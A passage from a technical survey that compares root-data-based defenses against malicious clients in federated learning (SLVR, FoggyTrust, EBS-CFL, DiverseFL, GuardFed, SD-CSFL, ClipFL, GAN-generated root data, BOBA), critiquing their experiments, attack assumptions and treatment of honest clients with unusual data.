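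The defenses with fixed root data did badly. Two of them set a limit based on the length of an update trained on the MNIST images, and they rejected every update from the SVHN clients. The cause was the reverse of the problem with SVHN root data. The model had already learnt handwriting, so the MNIST update was short, while the clients' unfamiliar house numbers produced long updates. Choi and colleagues report that earlier methods lost up to 30% in accuracy and that SLVR kept improving throughout. They show the results as curves and don't state SLVR's final accuracy in the text.

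Some of the drop in accuracy would appear under any defense, because the test set changes when the clients' data does. Accuracy is measured on MNIST at first and then on MNIST and SVHN together. If both test sets are used in full, 72% of the combined images are house numbers from SVHN. A model that got 97% of MNIST and 10% of SVHN right would fall from 97% to 34% without becoming any worse at handwriting. Whether accuracy recovers afterwards is therefore better evidence than the size of the drop.

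The comparison did not include FLTrust, which would shorten a long update to the length of the MNIST reference update rather than reject it, and might also give it a low trust score. It is unclear whether the model would still have learned anything from the SVHN clients.

A more serious limitation is that Choi and colleagues switched off SLVR's own length check for this test, so the version that adapted to SVHN is not the one they tested against attacks. The check compares each update's length with the median. A separate defense using the same rule was among those that failed to adapt, because the SVHN updates were longer than the median, so the complete version of SLVR might also reject the new clients.

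A committee of other clients can also be unfair to a minority. If SLVR assumes ten malicious clients out of 100, and 20 honest clients have just switched to SVHN, a committee of 21 will contain about four SVHN clients on average. These members are the most likely to report that another SVHN client's model is an improvement, but SLVR discards the five highest scores. The remaining scores will mostly come from MNIST clients, and the model may well have become worse at recognizing their handwritten digits.

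Without the length check, SLVR drops exactly ten clients per round, so at least ten of the 20 new SVHN clients always get through. Unlike in FLTrust, their influence doesn't depend on a score that can shrink towards zero. This may largely explain why SLVR adapted.

### When the checkers lie

When clients check one another, attackers can corrupt the checks too. A malicious client could submit mislabelled examples to make honest models appear to fail. Choi and colleagues consider the most extreme case, in which every malicious checker gives other attackers the maximum score of 1 and honest clients the minimum of −1. They prove that no other false scores would help the attackers more, and they let attackers score this way in their experiments.

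The committee size guarantees an honest majority, but an honest majority alone doesn't make the average safe. With ten attackers and a committee of 21, discarding five scores from each end removes all the false scores only if at most five attackers are on the committee. If all ten were on it, five false scores would remain among the 11 averaged, enough to rank any attacker above any ordinary honest client.

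Random selection makes this very unlikely, because only about 0.5% of committees would have more than five attackers. With 20 attackers and committees of 41, the equivalent figure is about 12%, though usually only one or two false scores would remain among 21 scores. That could still exclude an honest client from a round, since accuracy changes little from one round to the next late in training.

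With 10% malicious clients using attacks designed for each defense, SLVR reached 73.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds. The best of the other methods reached 29.1%, even though it had 10,000 root images from the same dataset as the clients. With 20% malicious clients, SLVR's accuracy was still about 72% after 1,000 rounds. Against simpler attacks, all the methods did about equally well.

### What the checking costs

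Keeping all this secret takes a lot of time and data transfer. Choi and colleagues timed the calculations on a laptop that simulated three computers, with ten examples from each checker. For 20 clients and a small model with 60,000 parameters, the accuracy check took 20 seconds per round on a simulated local network and 175 seconds on a slower one. For ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, it took about seven minutes on the local network and 58 minutes on the slower one, where 1,000 rounds would take around 40 days. The length check for ResNet-18 also moved 9.6 gigabytes of data per round.

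These timings are for 20 clients, two of them malicious, which requires 100 pairs of models and checkers. With 100 clients and ten attackers, there would be 2,100 pairs. Better hardware can run many of the calculations at the same time, but Choi and colleagues accept that scaling remains a problem. Another version of SLVR measures how confident a model is instead of how accurate, much like Sageflow's entropy filter. It takes about half as long and resisted the attacks about as well. The timings also assume that the three computers follow the protocol, and protecting against computers that don't would take longer.

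### Beyond digits

Both experiments use small pictures of digits. Choi and colleagues use hospitals to explain why client data change, but they don't test medical data. Images from two hospitals' scanners could differ much more subtly than handwriting and house numbers do, and the hospitals' patients might also have different diseases.

The survey by Huang and colleagues includes more varied datasets. PACS shows the same seven classes as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and another dataset contains office objects photographed with different cameras. The survey uses these to study how well models generalize, without attackers. Giving the server the photographs and the clients the sketches would turn PACS into a test of feature mismatch, and a run with only honest clients would show how much of the damage comes from the root data. FoggyTrust's experiment with wildlife cameras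 moves beyond digits and uses different root data for different groups of clients.

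## One root dataset for each group of clients: FoggyTrust

If no single root dataset can resemble every client, a server could keep several. Cao and colleagues suggested a version of this, a hierarchical root of trust, as future work. The root data would contain subsets with different levels of trust, and the more trusted subsets would have more influence. For example, a company might trust sentences typed by its employees more than sentences from the internet, some of which an attacker could have planted.

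In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) use several root datasets for a different purpose, which is to represent different groups of clients. They trust all the datasets equally. They assume that clients who differ widely overall often fall into groups whose members are alike. For example, people in Wisconsin may type much like one another but somewhat differently from people in Alabama, so each state could have its own root dataset.

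### Scores inside groups, plain averaging between them

FoggyTrust places a small server, called a fog node, between each group of clients and the central server. In each round, the node runs ordinary FLTrust on its group, using its own root data. The central server combines the group results without scoring them, using one of three methods:

- FedAvg takes their weighted average.
- FedAdam also adapts the step size for each model parameter to the sizes of recent updates.
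- SCAFFOLD adds correction terms during local training, to stop differing data from pulling the updates apart.

With FedAvg, the global update is

g = p₁g⁽¹⁾ + … + p_K g⁽ᴷ⁾

where g⁽ᵏ⁾ is the FLTrust result for group k and p_k is the group's share of all the clients' data. The trust scores only divide a group's share among its members, so a group with unusual data keeps its share however much it differs from the others.

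In the earlier three-class example, suppose the C specialist has its own group and the other two clients form a second one. Each group has root data that match its honest member, and all clients have equal amounts of data. The specialist's weight rises from 8% to 33%, and the ratio of correct to wrong signal on class C rises from 2.1:1 to about 9:1. The attacker still has almost a third of the weight because only a tenth of its examples have false labels, so it scores 0.96 even against well-matched root data.

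### Large gains on CIFAR-10, but only under two attacks

Rassou and Gonzalez follow the FLTrust experiments, with 100 clients, a client skew of q = 0.5 and 20% malicious clients. They group clients by dominant label, which gives ten groups of ten. Each group has 100 root examples with the same class proportions as its clients' data, so about half come from the dominant class.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

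| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, FedAvg | FoggyTrust, FedAdam | FoggyTrust, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Label flipping | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 51.4 |
| Krum | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 49.2 |
| Trim | 32.6 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Scaling | 50.4 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 55.6 |

With FedAvg, FoggyTrust gains 16 percentage points under the Krum attack and 19 under the Trim attack. Under label flipping, all three versions do slightly worse than FLTrust. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that false labels produce plausible updates, and that a group of ten has less room for error than a pool of 100.

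Without an attack, the gain is at most 1.7 points. If FLTrust had been losing much useful information by down-weighting honest clients, better-matched root data should have helped here too. In the one-hot model, an honest client scores 0.6 against FLTrust's balanced root data and 1 against its own group's data. Because all the honest clients score 0.6 under FLTrust, none loses weight relative to the others, and the low scores matter only when attackers also receive weight. Twenty attackers who each scored 1 would hold 29% of the weight under FLTrust and, if spread evenly over the groups, 20% under FoggyTrust.

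The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a single root dataset leaves out some group entirely, which is when separate root datasets should help most.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the differences between FLTrust and FoggyTrust with FedAvg are small and mixed. The largest are both under the Trim attack, where FoggyTrust is 3.3 points better on MNIST and 1.6 points worse on Fashion-MNIST. Some of this is probably noise, since plain federated averaging on Fashion-MNIST was more accurate with label flipping (89.4%) than with no attack (88.9%).

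### The baseline is weaker than the published one

Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce FLTrust's published accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was about 82% without an attack. They suspect an undisclosed starting checkpoint or preprocessing step. They also mention the size of their model, ResNet-20, as a possible cause, but Cao and colleagues used the same architecture, learning rate and number of rounds.

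In the original experiments, the Krum and Trim attacks lowered FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by no more than two points, so FoggyTrust would have had almost no lost accuracy to recover. Its large gains may therefore depend on whatever made FLTrust fail in the new runs. Rassou and Gonzalez also didn't test the adaptive attack or design an attack against FoggyTrust itself.

### Wildlife cameras in three reserves

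The most realistic test uses Snapshot Safari, a collection of photographs in 151 categories taken by automatic wildlife cameras. Rassou and Gonzalez chose three sites with different landscapes: the Karoo, a semi-desert in South Africa; Kruger, a South African savanna; and the Serengeti, a grassland in Tanzania. Each site has ten clients and its own root dataset of 100 images. Six of the 30 clients are malicious.

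Here the groups are geographic, and both the animals and their surroundings differ between sites. Under the Trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy falls from 63.8% to 43.0%, and FoggyTrust's from 64.6% to 60.3%. But plain federated averaging is the most accurate method with no attack, under label flipping, and under the Trim attack.

Rassou and Gonzalez attribute this to differences in weather, daylight and camera position within each site. An honest client whose cameras mostly photograph at night may still look unusual compared with its group's root data. A hundred images is also a small sample for so many categories and conditions. Dividing a site into smaller groups would make the clients in each group more alike, but the server would need more root datasets and each group would have fewer honest clients.

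Differences within groups can't fully explain why an undefended average resists the Trim attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the same attack reduces federated averaging to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The attack seems to have been weak on the wildlife data, perhaps because training lasted only 200 rounds instead of 1,500 or more. In that case, FLTrust's scoring or rescaling probably amplified an attack that plain averaging would have diluted. FoggyTrust avoided most of that damage, but the test doesn't show that it protects better than no defense.

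### More root data or better-matched root data?

Ten groups with 100 root examples each need 1,000 examples, ten times as many as FLTrust uses. When Rassou and Gonzalez instead divided 100 examples among the ten groups, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%, while FLTrust reached 95.2% with a single set of 100.

Missing classes are a likely reason. If a group has ten root images and each has a 50% chance of showing the dominant digit, about five of the ten digits will be missing on average. The reference update is then computed without correct examples of those digits, even though half of the clients' data is from other classes than the dominant one.

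The experiments don't include FLTrust with a single root dataset of 1,000 examples, which would show how much of FoggyTrust's gain comes from matching root data to client groups and how much from extra data. FLTrust gained little from larger root datasets on MNIST, which suggests that quantity alone doesn't explain the gain. But FoggyTrust's large gains are on CIFAR-10, where the effect of quantity may differ.

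### A client in the wrong group

A real server can't group clients by dominant label, because it doesn't have access to their labels. It would have to group them by something observable, such as location, which may not match the differences in their data.

Poor grouping can be worse for an unusual client than no grouping. In the one-hot model with q = 0.5, an honest client placed in the wrong group scores 0.29, while the group's nine other clients score 1. Its weight within the group is 3%, instead of the 10% it would have in the right group. With a single balanced root dataset, it would have the same weight as every other honest client. If the model can learn only how common each class is, as in the earlier shared-feature example, the misplaced client's cosine is −0.11 and FLTrust gives it zero weight.

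### Attackers concentrated in one group

Small groups are also easier to take over. Six attackers are 6% of 100 clients but a majority in a group of ten. If 20 of the 100 clients are malicious and are spread at random across ten groups of ten, there is about a 4% chance that at least one group has a malicious majority, and roughly a two in three chance that at least one has four or more malicious clients.

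FLTrust can sometimes withstand a malicious majority. Cao and colleagues found that it withstood adaptive attacks with 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset. The greater danger is a group made up entirely of attackers. Suppose ten attackers each have a trust score of 0.01. In a single pool with 90 honest clients who each score 0.6, the attackers would have about 0.2% of the total weight. If they formed their own group, FLTrust would divide their scores by the group's total, which would cancel out the low scores and give them the group's full 10%. Rescaling limits the length of their combined update, but they can largely choose its direction.

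*FedAegis*, an earlier method by Zhou, Li and colleagues, also groups clients under nearby servers, but it uses trimmed mean or the median inside each group and needs no root data. It assumes that attackers compromise devices remotely and can't change which server a device connects to. Even then, Zhou, Li and colleagues expect it to work only if the compromised devices aren't all concentrated under one or a few servers, a condition that grouping clients this way requires. Because *FedAegis* came earlier, it also casts doubt on Rassou and Gonzalez's suggestion that theirs is the first defense against malicious clients designed for settings where clients' data differ.

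The central server could score the groups as well. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) describes a method that averages the updates inside each cluster, then applies a defense to the cluster averages, optionally with the server's own validation data. But one malicious client may corrupt a whole cluster, so a defense that can handle q₀ attackers handles only q₀/m when clusters have m members. With 20 attackers spread at random over ten groups of ten, only about one group would be free of attackers on average.

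FoggyTrust could avoid this weakness by scoring clients first and then groups. But scoring the groups against a common root dataset would bring back the original problem for groups with unusual data.

### Letting clients find their own group

Rassou and Gonzalez leave learned groups to future work, but Li, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *EBS-CFL*, had already combined them with FLTrust's scores. Their server keeps several models, one for each cluster of clients, and never merges them. Training works as follows:

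1. The server splits its root data into portions. For each portion, it finds the model with the lowest loss, trains that model on the portion and adds the result to that cluster's reference update.
2. In each round, every client tries all the models on its own data and trains the one with the lowest loss.
3. The server scores the client's update against the reference update for the chosen cluster, then combines the cluster's updates as in FLTrust.

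An encoding scheme lets the server apply the scores without seeing the updates or the choice of cluster. Nobody has to know the groups in advance, but the root data must contain examples that resemble each group.

Li and colleagues compared FoggyTrust with FLTrust and with IFCA, which forms clusters in the same way but has no defense. The table shows final accuracy in per cent with 40% malicious clients. Li and colleagues don't name the dataset for these runs, but the accuracy levels suggest CIFAR-10. The Sine attack imitates the direction of a typical honest update while differing from the other clients' updates.

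| Dirichlet parameter | Attack | FLTrust | IFCA | EBS-CFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Label flipping | 49.5 | 48.2 | 62.1 |
| 0.1 | Sine | 47.3 | 12.3 | 60.6 |
| 0.9 | Label flipping | 57.9 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| 0.9 | Sine | 59.6 | 41.5 | 66.7 |

Clusters alone give little protection, as IFCA's results show. EBS-CFL leads FLTrust by about 13 points when clients differ most and by 7 or 8 when they differ less, as one would expect if matched root data help. But EBS-CFL also leads by 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 when all clients have similar data and there are no real groups to find. Those runs used mostly different attacks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the advantage probably comes from something other than matched root data. Step length is one possible source, because Li and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to cancel the effect of FLTrust's rescaling.

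In those runs, FLTrust reached 64% to 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under all five attacks, including Krum and Trim. This is again well below the published 82%, but it is not the collapse that Rassou and Gonzalez saw with skewed clients.

Unlike FLTrust, EBS-CFL computes its reference updates only once, before training begins. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a partly poisoned model can't distort later reference updates. However, a direction that suits an untrained model may be wrong later. Once the model has learnt the patterns in the root data that shaped the reference updates, honest clients may need to move it in a different or even opposite direction, which would lower their scores.

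FoggyTrust's main formula divides by the total trust score within each cluster, but its pseudocode divides by the total across all clusters. If the experiments used the pseudocode, a cluster with 5% of the total score would take steps a twentieth as long as under the main formula. This would slow learning in small clusters, for the unusual clients that clustering is meant to help.

Learned groups also make it easier for attackers to concentrate in one cluster. A malicious client can claim to belong to any cluster, and the encoding prevents the server from seeing how many have chosen the same one. The damage should stay within that cluster because each cluster has its own model, but separate models also prevent honest clients in different clusters from learning from one another.

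### A separate reference for every client

At the other extreme from FLTrust, each client could be its own group. DiverseFL is based on this idea. Each client sends a sample of its data once to a secure enclave, a protected part of the server's processor that even the server's administrator can't inspect. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) presented the method and tested it with samples of 1% or 3% of each client's data.

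In every round, the enclave trains the current model on each client's sample to produce a reference update. It accepts the client's own update if its dot product with the reference update is positive and its length is between half and twice that of the reference update. It then averages the accepted updates with equal weight.

Prakash and colleagues tracked these comparisons for individual clients. They sorted MNIST by digit and divided it among 23 clients, so most clients had only one or two digits. Five clients had faults that flipped their labels. The dot product was positive in all 1,000 rounds for each of the ten normal clients they plotted, and in at most three rounds for the three faulty clients they plotted. When the reference matches the client, honest data no longer look suspicious, even if they are extremely skewed.

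DiverseFL was also more accurate than FLTrust, which used a random 1% of the training data as its root dataset. Prakash and colleagues attribute FLTrust's lower accuracy to the difference between that dataset and each client's data.

These results depend on Prakash and colleagues' assumption that clients follow the protocol and provide clean data, then suffer hardware or software faults during training. That assumption may be reasonable for accredited hospitals bound by agreements, but not for clients that might deliberately corrupt their samples.

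Better matching also can't replace data that the remaining honest clients don't have. When five of the 23 clients sent random noise, DiverseFL reached 80.8% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 81.0% reached by a server that was given the list of faulty clients. With 17 faulty clients, both reached only 28.5%, because the remaining six clients held about a quarter of the data and only a few of the ten classes.

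## Filling out the root data with generated examples

Root data that match the clients better usually have to be larger too, as FoggyTrust's ten separate sets were. Generating examples is an easy way to enlarge the set, but whether it also makes the set more like the clients' data depends on where the generator's information comes from. A generator fitted to the server's own records has no information beyond them. One pretrained on internet images covers a much wider range, but has no information specific to these clients. A generator trained against the global model reflects whatever the clients, honest or not, have contributed to that model.

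### GuardFed: sampling more records from a small table

*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the server 1% of the training data as a seed and generates another 4%. The data are tables of facts about people, so it uses a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that represents the values in each column separately from how the columns vary together.

Suppose the seed has four records, all of men. Their ages are 25, 30, 40 and 60, and their incomes are 20,000, 35,000, 30,000 and 50,000. The server then works as follows:

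1. It replaces each value with its rank in the column, written as a fraction. Dividing the ranks by five gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
2. It converts each fraction to the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. The four points are −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84.
3. It measures how the converted columns vary together. Here age and income have a correlation of 0.83.
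4. It draws new points from a joint bell curve with that correlation, for example 0.1 for age and 0.7 for income.
5. It reverses the conversion. These points correspond to the fractions 0.54 and 0.76, and the next values up in the original columns are 40 and 50,000.

No seed record describes a 40-year-old earning 50,000, so the combination is new, but both values come from the seed. Interpolating between seed values would give an age of 37 and an income of 47,000, which are still within the seed's range. The column for sex contains only "male", so the last step always returns "male", however many records the server samples.

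A rare group does a little better. If one of 100 seed records describes a woman, about four of 400 sampled records will too. But the copula uses a single correlation for each pair of columns across the whole table. If income rises with age among the men and falls with age among the women, the sampled women will mostly follow the men's pattern.

Sampling more records therefore makes the server's data match the fitted model more closely, but not necessarily the clients' data. If the copula's assumptions are roughly right, sampling can smooth out some of the chance irregularities in a small seed, but it can't correct a seed drawn from people unlike the clients.

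### GuardFed's results and the missing test

GuardFed scores a client by multiplying FLTrust's trust score by a penalty for unfairness:

Trustᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)) × e^(−τFᵢ)

Fᵢ is the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of actual positive cases that the client's model identifies in the server's records. The parameter τ sets the severity of the penalty for this gap. At τ = 10, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the score by 0.61 and a gap of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.05. The server gives equal weight to every update whose score is above a threshold and ignores the rest.

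This makes a missing group a bigger problem than it is in FLTrust. If the seed contains no women, Fᵢ is undefined, and if it contains very few, one or two predictions can change Fᵢ substantially. An honest client whose records are almost all of men might also lose trust both because its update points in an unusual direction and because its model works poorly for women. To make the reference model fairer, GuardFed reweights the server's records so that group and label become independent. Each group's total share stays the same, so a group that makes up 2% of the records still gets 2% of the weight.

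Li and colleagues used two datasets. In COMPAS, the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and defendants are grouped by race. In Adult, the task is to predict income, and people are grouped by sex. A fifth of the clients were malicious. In the split attack, some attackers swap the group labels in their data before training, while others send updates designed to lower accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent, then the final model's gap between groups, for the less similar of the two client splits.

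| Dataset | Attack | FedAvg | Median | FLTrust | GuardFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 65.5 / 0.152 | 65.7 / 0.194 | 64.6 / 0.200 | 66.1 / 0.047 |
| COMPAS | Split | 54.6 / 0.034 | 65.3 / 0.258 | 63.2 / 0.217 | 65.8 / 0.055 |
| Adult | None | 82.2 / 0.055 | 81.5 / 0.065 | 82.0 / 0.248 | 82.1 / 0.033 |
| Adult | Split | 78.3 / 0.025 | 82.1 / 0.018 | 81.7 / 0.220 | 82.6 / 0.015 |

Federated averaging's small gaps between groups under attack don't count as fairness, because the model fails for every group. GuardFed has much smaller gaps than FLTrust, but it screens clients for these gaps and FLTrust doesn't. GuardFed's accuracy is at most 2.7 points higher than FLTrust's here, so the comparison shows little about the effect of the generated records.

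A better test increased the server's data from 1% of the dataset's size, all of it real, to 10%. Accuracy on Adult rose and the gap between groups shrank. Under the split attack, the gap fell from about 0.07 at 4% to 0.01 at 10%. The extra records appear to be synthetic, which would mean that generation helped without adding data from new people. But no run used 5% real data, so the test doesn't show how much a server loses by generating records instead of collecting them.

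Li and colleagues also never skewed the seed, shrank it below 1% or removed a group from it. Their clients did not differ much either. With two classes and a Dirichlet parameter of 5, each class makes up between 35% and 65% of the data for about two thirds of clients, although they call this setting highly non-IID. GuardFed's results therefore support generating examples to remedy size mismatch when the seed is representative, but Li and colleagues did not test class or feature mismatch.

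### What a pretrained generator can add

A server that knows what its root data is missing could generate examples with a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion. These models produce pictures from a written description, so a server with no photographs of kangaroos can still obtain pictures of them.

| What the root data lack | Sampling from a model of the seed | Using a pretrained generator |
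|---|---|---|
| Enough examples of a class | Helps if the fitted model is accurate | Helps if the generator depicts the class well |
| Any examples of a class the server knows about | No help | Helps on the same condition |
| A class the server doesn't know about | No help | No help |
| Local features, such as the look of one hospital's scans | No help | Helps only if someone can describe them |

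Clients and server usually agree on the list of classes before training, so an unknown class may be uncommon. Unknown varieties within a class, such as a new form of a disease or a regional spelling, are more likely, and the server's operator can't write prompts for varieties they don't know about.

Generated images also introduce a feature mismatch, since they don't look quite like any client's photographs. In the benchmark that used house-number images as root data for clients with handwritten digits, FLTrust, which computes a reference update from the root images, failed badly. Sageflow, which only tests the clients' models on root images, mostly worked. Generated images would therefore probably be safer for testing models than for computing a reference update.

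### SD-CSFL: judging clients on generated pictures

In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues (2026) use generated images only for testing. They used ChatGPT-3.5 to list attributes for each class, such as a bird's plumage and surroundings, combined these into prompts for Stable Diffusion, and generated 14,523 images for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for a dataset of 525 bird species, or 39 per species. They asked for unrealistic images with bold brushstrokes, reasoning that these would make the predictions of malicious models more erratic than those of honest models. In their appendix, however, they call the images photorealistic.

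The server runs each client's model on these images and calculates the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty that Sageflow also uses. It accepts only the clients whose entropy falls between the 30th and 70th percentiles. These cutoffs move with the clients' scores, unlike Sageflow's fixed threshold, so a shift that affects all the scores equally does not change which clients are accepted.

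This may be why the method tolerates a large domain gap. Alharbi and colleagues measured the similarity between the generated and real images and found that the two sets formed clearly separate clusters. They present this separation as evidence of privacy because the generated images reveal nothing about the clients' data, but it is equally evidence of feature mismatch. Replacing the generated images with held-out CIFAR-10 images made the defense only slightly more accurate.

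Skewed client data made the scores less reliable. With 40% malicious clients, lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.9 to 0.5 raised the share of honest clients rejected from 17% to 20%, but the server still caught every attacker. With a wider band, from the 13th to the 88th percentile, the same change raised the share of honest clients rejected from only 8% to 11% and lowered the share of attackers caught from 75% to 56%. Balancing the classes in the generated set improved accuracy and resistance to backdoors when clients' data differed, but made no clear difference when their data was similar.

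The reported rates don't fit the rule as described. Keeping only clients between the 30th and 70th percentiles means rejecting 60% of all clients. If 40% of clients are malicious and the server rejects them all, it must also reject a third of the honest ones, not 17%. The experiments may have set the thresholds differently.

Alharbi and colleagues also guarantee that the server rejects no more than a chosen share of honest clients, but they set that share at 60%. Even this guarantee assumes that attackers don't distort the ranking. With 30 clients, the accepted band holds 12. If 12 attackers had entropy in the middle of the honest clients' range, they would fill the band, and the server would reject all 18 honest clients. Attackers could aim for the middle by testing their models on similar pictures they generate themselves.

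SD-CSFL can also wrongly reject honest clients with atypical data. A client with data from only two classes may train a very confident model, whose low entropy puts it outside the band every time. In the basic version, the server doesn't send rejected clients the updated global model, so they keep training from their own older models and may drift further away. A variant sends them a slightly noisy copy of the global model, which gives wrongly rejected clients a better chance of getting back into the band.

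### ClipFL: real and generated images compared

An earlier defense provides a more direct comparison, though it doesn't involve attackers. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (Morafah, Chang and colleagues, 2024) presents ClipFL, which is designed to remove clients whose labels are wrong by accident. For 80 rounds, the server tests ten clients' models per round on its own images, averages the five most accurate and records a mark against the other five clients. It then permanently removes the half of all clients with the most marks and trains with the remaining clients for 40 more rounds.

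Morafah and colleagues first gave the server 5,000 real images held out from the clients' dataset, then replaced them with 10,000 Stable Diffusion images, equally divided among the classes. The table shows final accuracy (%) when half of the clients had false labels on 80% of their data. The data split for skewed clients used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

| Dataset | Client data | No removal | Real images | Generated images |
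|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 42.18 | 59.14 | 58.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Skewed | 34.59 | 48.34 | 47.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 31.71 | 41.21 | 40.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | Skewed | 31.35 | 37.02 | 36.37 |

Results with generated images were at most 0.58 points lower than with real images when clients were similar, and at most 0.65 points lower when they were skewed, including in the runs with 50% false labels. Real images did better in all eight comparisons, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but it is much smaller than the gain from removing bad clients. The generated set was twice as large, which may have hidden some of the difference in quality.

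ClipFL only needs to rank the clients, and a model trained on mostly false labels should do worse than an honest one on almost any recognisable picture of a cat or a lorry. Combining scores from several rounds also averages out some of the errors. The result therefore probably applies to crude label flipping on everyday objects that Stable Diffusion draws well. It is much weaker evidence about medical scans, or about attackers who keep their models accurate on ordinary images, as backdoor attackers do.

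It also doesn't mean that honest clients with unusual data were safe. Even with real images, 14 of the 50 clients that ClipFL removed in one skewed CIFAR-10 experiment had clean labels, compared with one in 50 when clients had similar data. Morafah and colleagues don't report these figures for generated images, and final accuracy could be similar even if ClipFL removed different clients.

A server that uses an outside generator must also trust its supplier. *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (2024) describes an attack in which poisoned synthetic data plant a backdoor in the global model, which then spreads to every client. The clients' own data are clean and their updates are all similar, so defenses that look for outliers miss the attack. In a defense like SD-CSFL, poisoned images could affect only which clients the server accepts, but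 in FLTrust they would shape the reference update.

### Generating root data from the global model

Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, need neither a seed nor an outside generator. In each round, the server trains a generator that takes random noise z and a class label y and produces an image G(z, y). It adjusts the generator to minimize

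average of ℓ(w; G(z, y), y)

where ℓ is the loss of the current global model w, which stays fixed. The generator thus learns to produce inputs that the global model assigns to the requested class. To a person they may look like nothing in particular. The server then tests the clients' models on these labelled inputs and, in the version called adaptive, accepts those that score above the round's average.

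The generated data change as the model learns, so they can reflect classes and local features that the server has never seen. The approach worked very well when clients were nearly alike. The table shows percentage accuracy with 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. The last column covers four attacks: random noise, reversed updates, label flipping and updates that oppose the average honest update.

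| Dataset | Dirichlet parameter | FedAvg, no attack | Adaptive version, no attack | Adaptive version, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99 | 98 | 11 to 98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 89 | 89 | 88 to 89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 85 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 88 | 88 | 87 to 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 69 | 71 | 41 to 67 |

When the clients' data was strongly skewed, the model did no better than guessing on Fashion-MNIST, even with no attackers. Zafar and colleagues write that their adaptive version keeps high accuracy with strongly skewed data, which is fair for most of the CIFAR-10 results but not for Fashion-MNIST.

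A likely cause is that the test measures agreement with the current global model. In the first round, that model has random weights, so its labels for the generated inputs are unrelated to the real classes. If the server happens to accept clients that hold only a few classes, the next global model will favour those classes, and so will the next set of labels. An honest client that holds one of the missing classes would then look wrong because its update contains something the model has not learned. When clients hold similar data, every accepted update covers all the classes, so the process can recover from a poor start.

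Rejecting clients below the average also excludes honest clients when nobody attacks. Even with nearly identical clients, the adaptive version rejected 21% of honest updates on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, though this did little harm to accuracy.

A malicious client can influence generated root data without access to the server's files. For example, if the server accepts one of the attacker's updates, the global model might start to label some 7s as 1s. When the server next generates a 1, the image may then have the features of a 7. Honest models will label it a 7 and score lower, while the attacker's model will label it a 1 and score higher, so one accepted update could make it easier to get the next one accepted. The attacker also receives the global model each round and can use it to train a similar generator and check an update before sending it. Zafar and colleagues did not test backdoors,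 and they leave attackers who adapt to the defense for future work.

Clients could instead send the server their class counts, feature averages or small generators trained on their own data. An honest hospital could then provide information about how its scans look, which neither a public image generator nor a global model early in training would supply. But an attacker could send false counts, or a generator that puts the wrong labels on realistic images. The server would need an independent way to check these contributions. If it checked them against a small root dataset that lacks the hospital's kind of scan, it could again mistake an honest contribution for a false one.

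## Scoring rules that rely less on the root data: BOBA, FLEST, KeTS and server learning

A server can also change how it uses the root data it already has. BOBA uses root data only to work out which classes a client's update reflects. FLEST combines the trust score with a measure of agreement between clients, and KeTS uses no root data. Server learning uses root data to train the global model as well as to filter clients, but it is designed for root data that are few and unlike the clients' data.

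### BOBA: honest updates as mixtures of classes

Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, assume that clients differ only in their class shares. One client may hold many 7s and another none, but everyone's 7s come from the same source. An honest client's expected gradient is then an average of one gradient per class, weighted by the client's class shares:

E[gᵢ] = pᵢ₁h₁ + pᵢ₂h₂ + … + pᵢ_c h_c

Here h₁ is the expected gradient on examples of class 1, pᵢ₁ is client i's share of that class, and c is the number of classes. A client with 80% 7s and 20% 1s should send 0.8 times the gradient for 7s plus 0.2 times the gradient for 1s, apart from sampling noise. The formula is exact for a single gradient but approximate when clients train for several steps before sending an update.

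With three classes, the class gradients are the corners of a triangle, and every honest client's update lies somewhere on that triangle. With ten classes, the equivalent shape has ten corners and only nine dimensions, while a typical model's updates have 100,000 or more, so most tampered updates will fall outside the shape. An honest client with unusual class shares has an update near a corner instead of the middle, and BOBA does not penalize it for that.

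The server has to find this shape without seeing the clients' data:

1. It computes one gradient for each class from its own examples and fits a flat space through them as a first guess.
2. It keeps the n − f client gradients closest to that space, where n is the number of clients and f is the assumed maximum number of attackers, and refits the space to those gradients alone.
3. It repeats step 2 until the space stops changing, then moves every client gradient to the nearest point in the space.
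4. It moves its own class gradients into the same space and calculates which class shares, adding up to 1, would produce each client's point.
5. It rejects clients with a strongly negative share of any class and averages the others with equal weight.

An honest client can get a slightly negative share of a class it doesn't hold, because the server's estimates contain errors. Bao and He therefore reject a client only if one of its shares is below −0.5. If too few clients pass, the server accepts the n − f clients whose lowest shares are the least negative.

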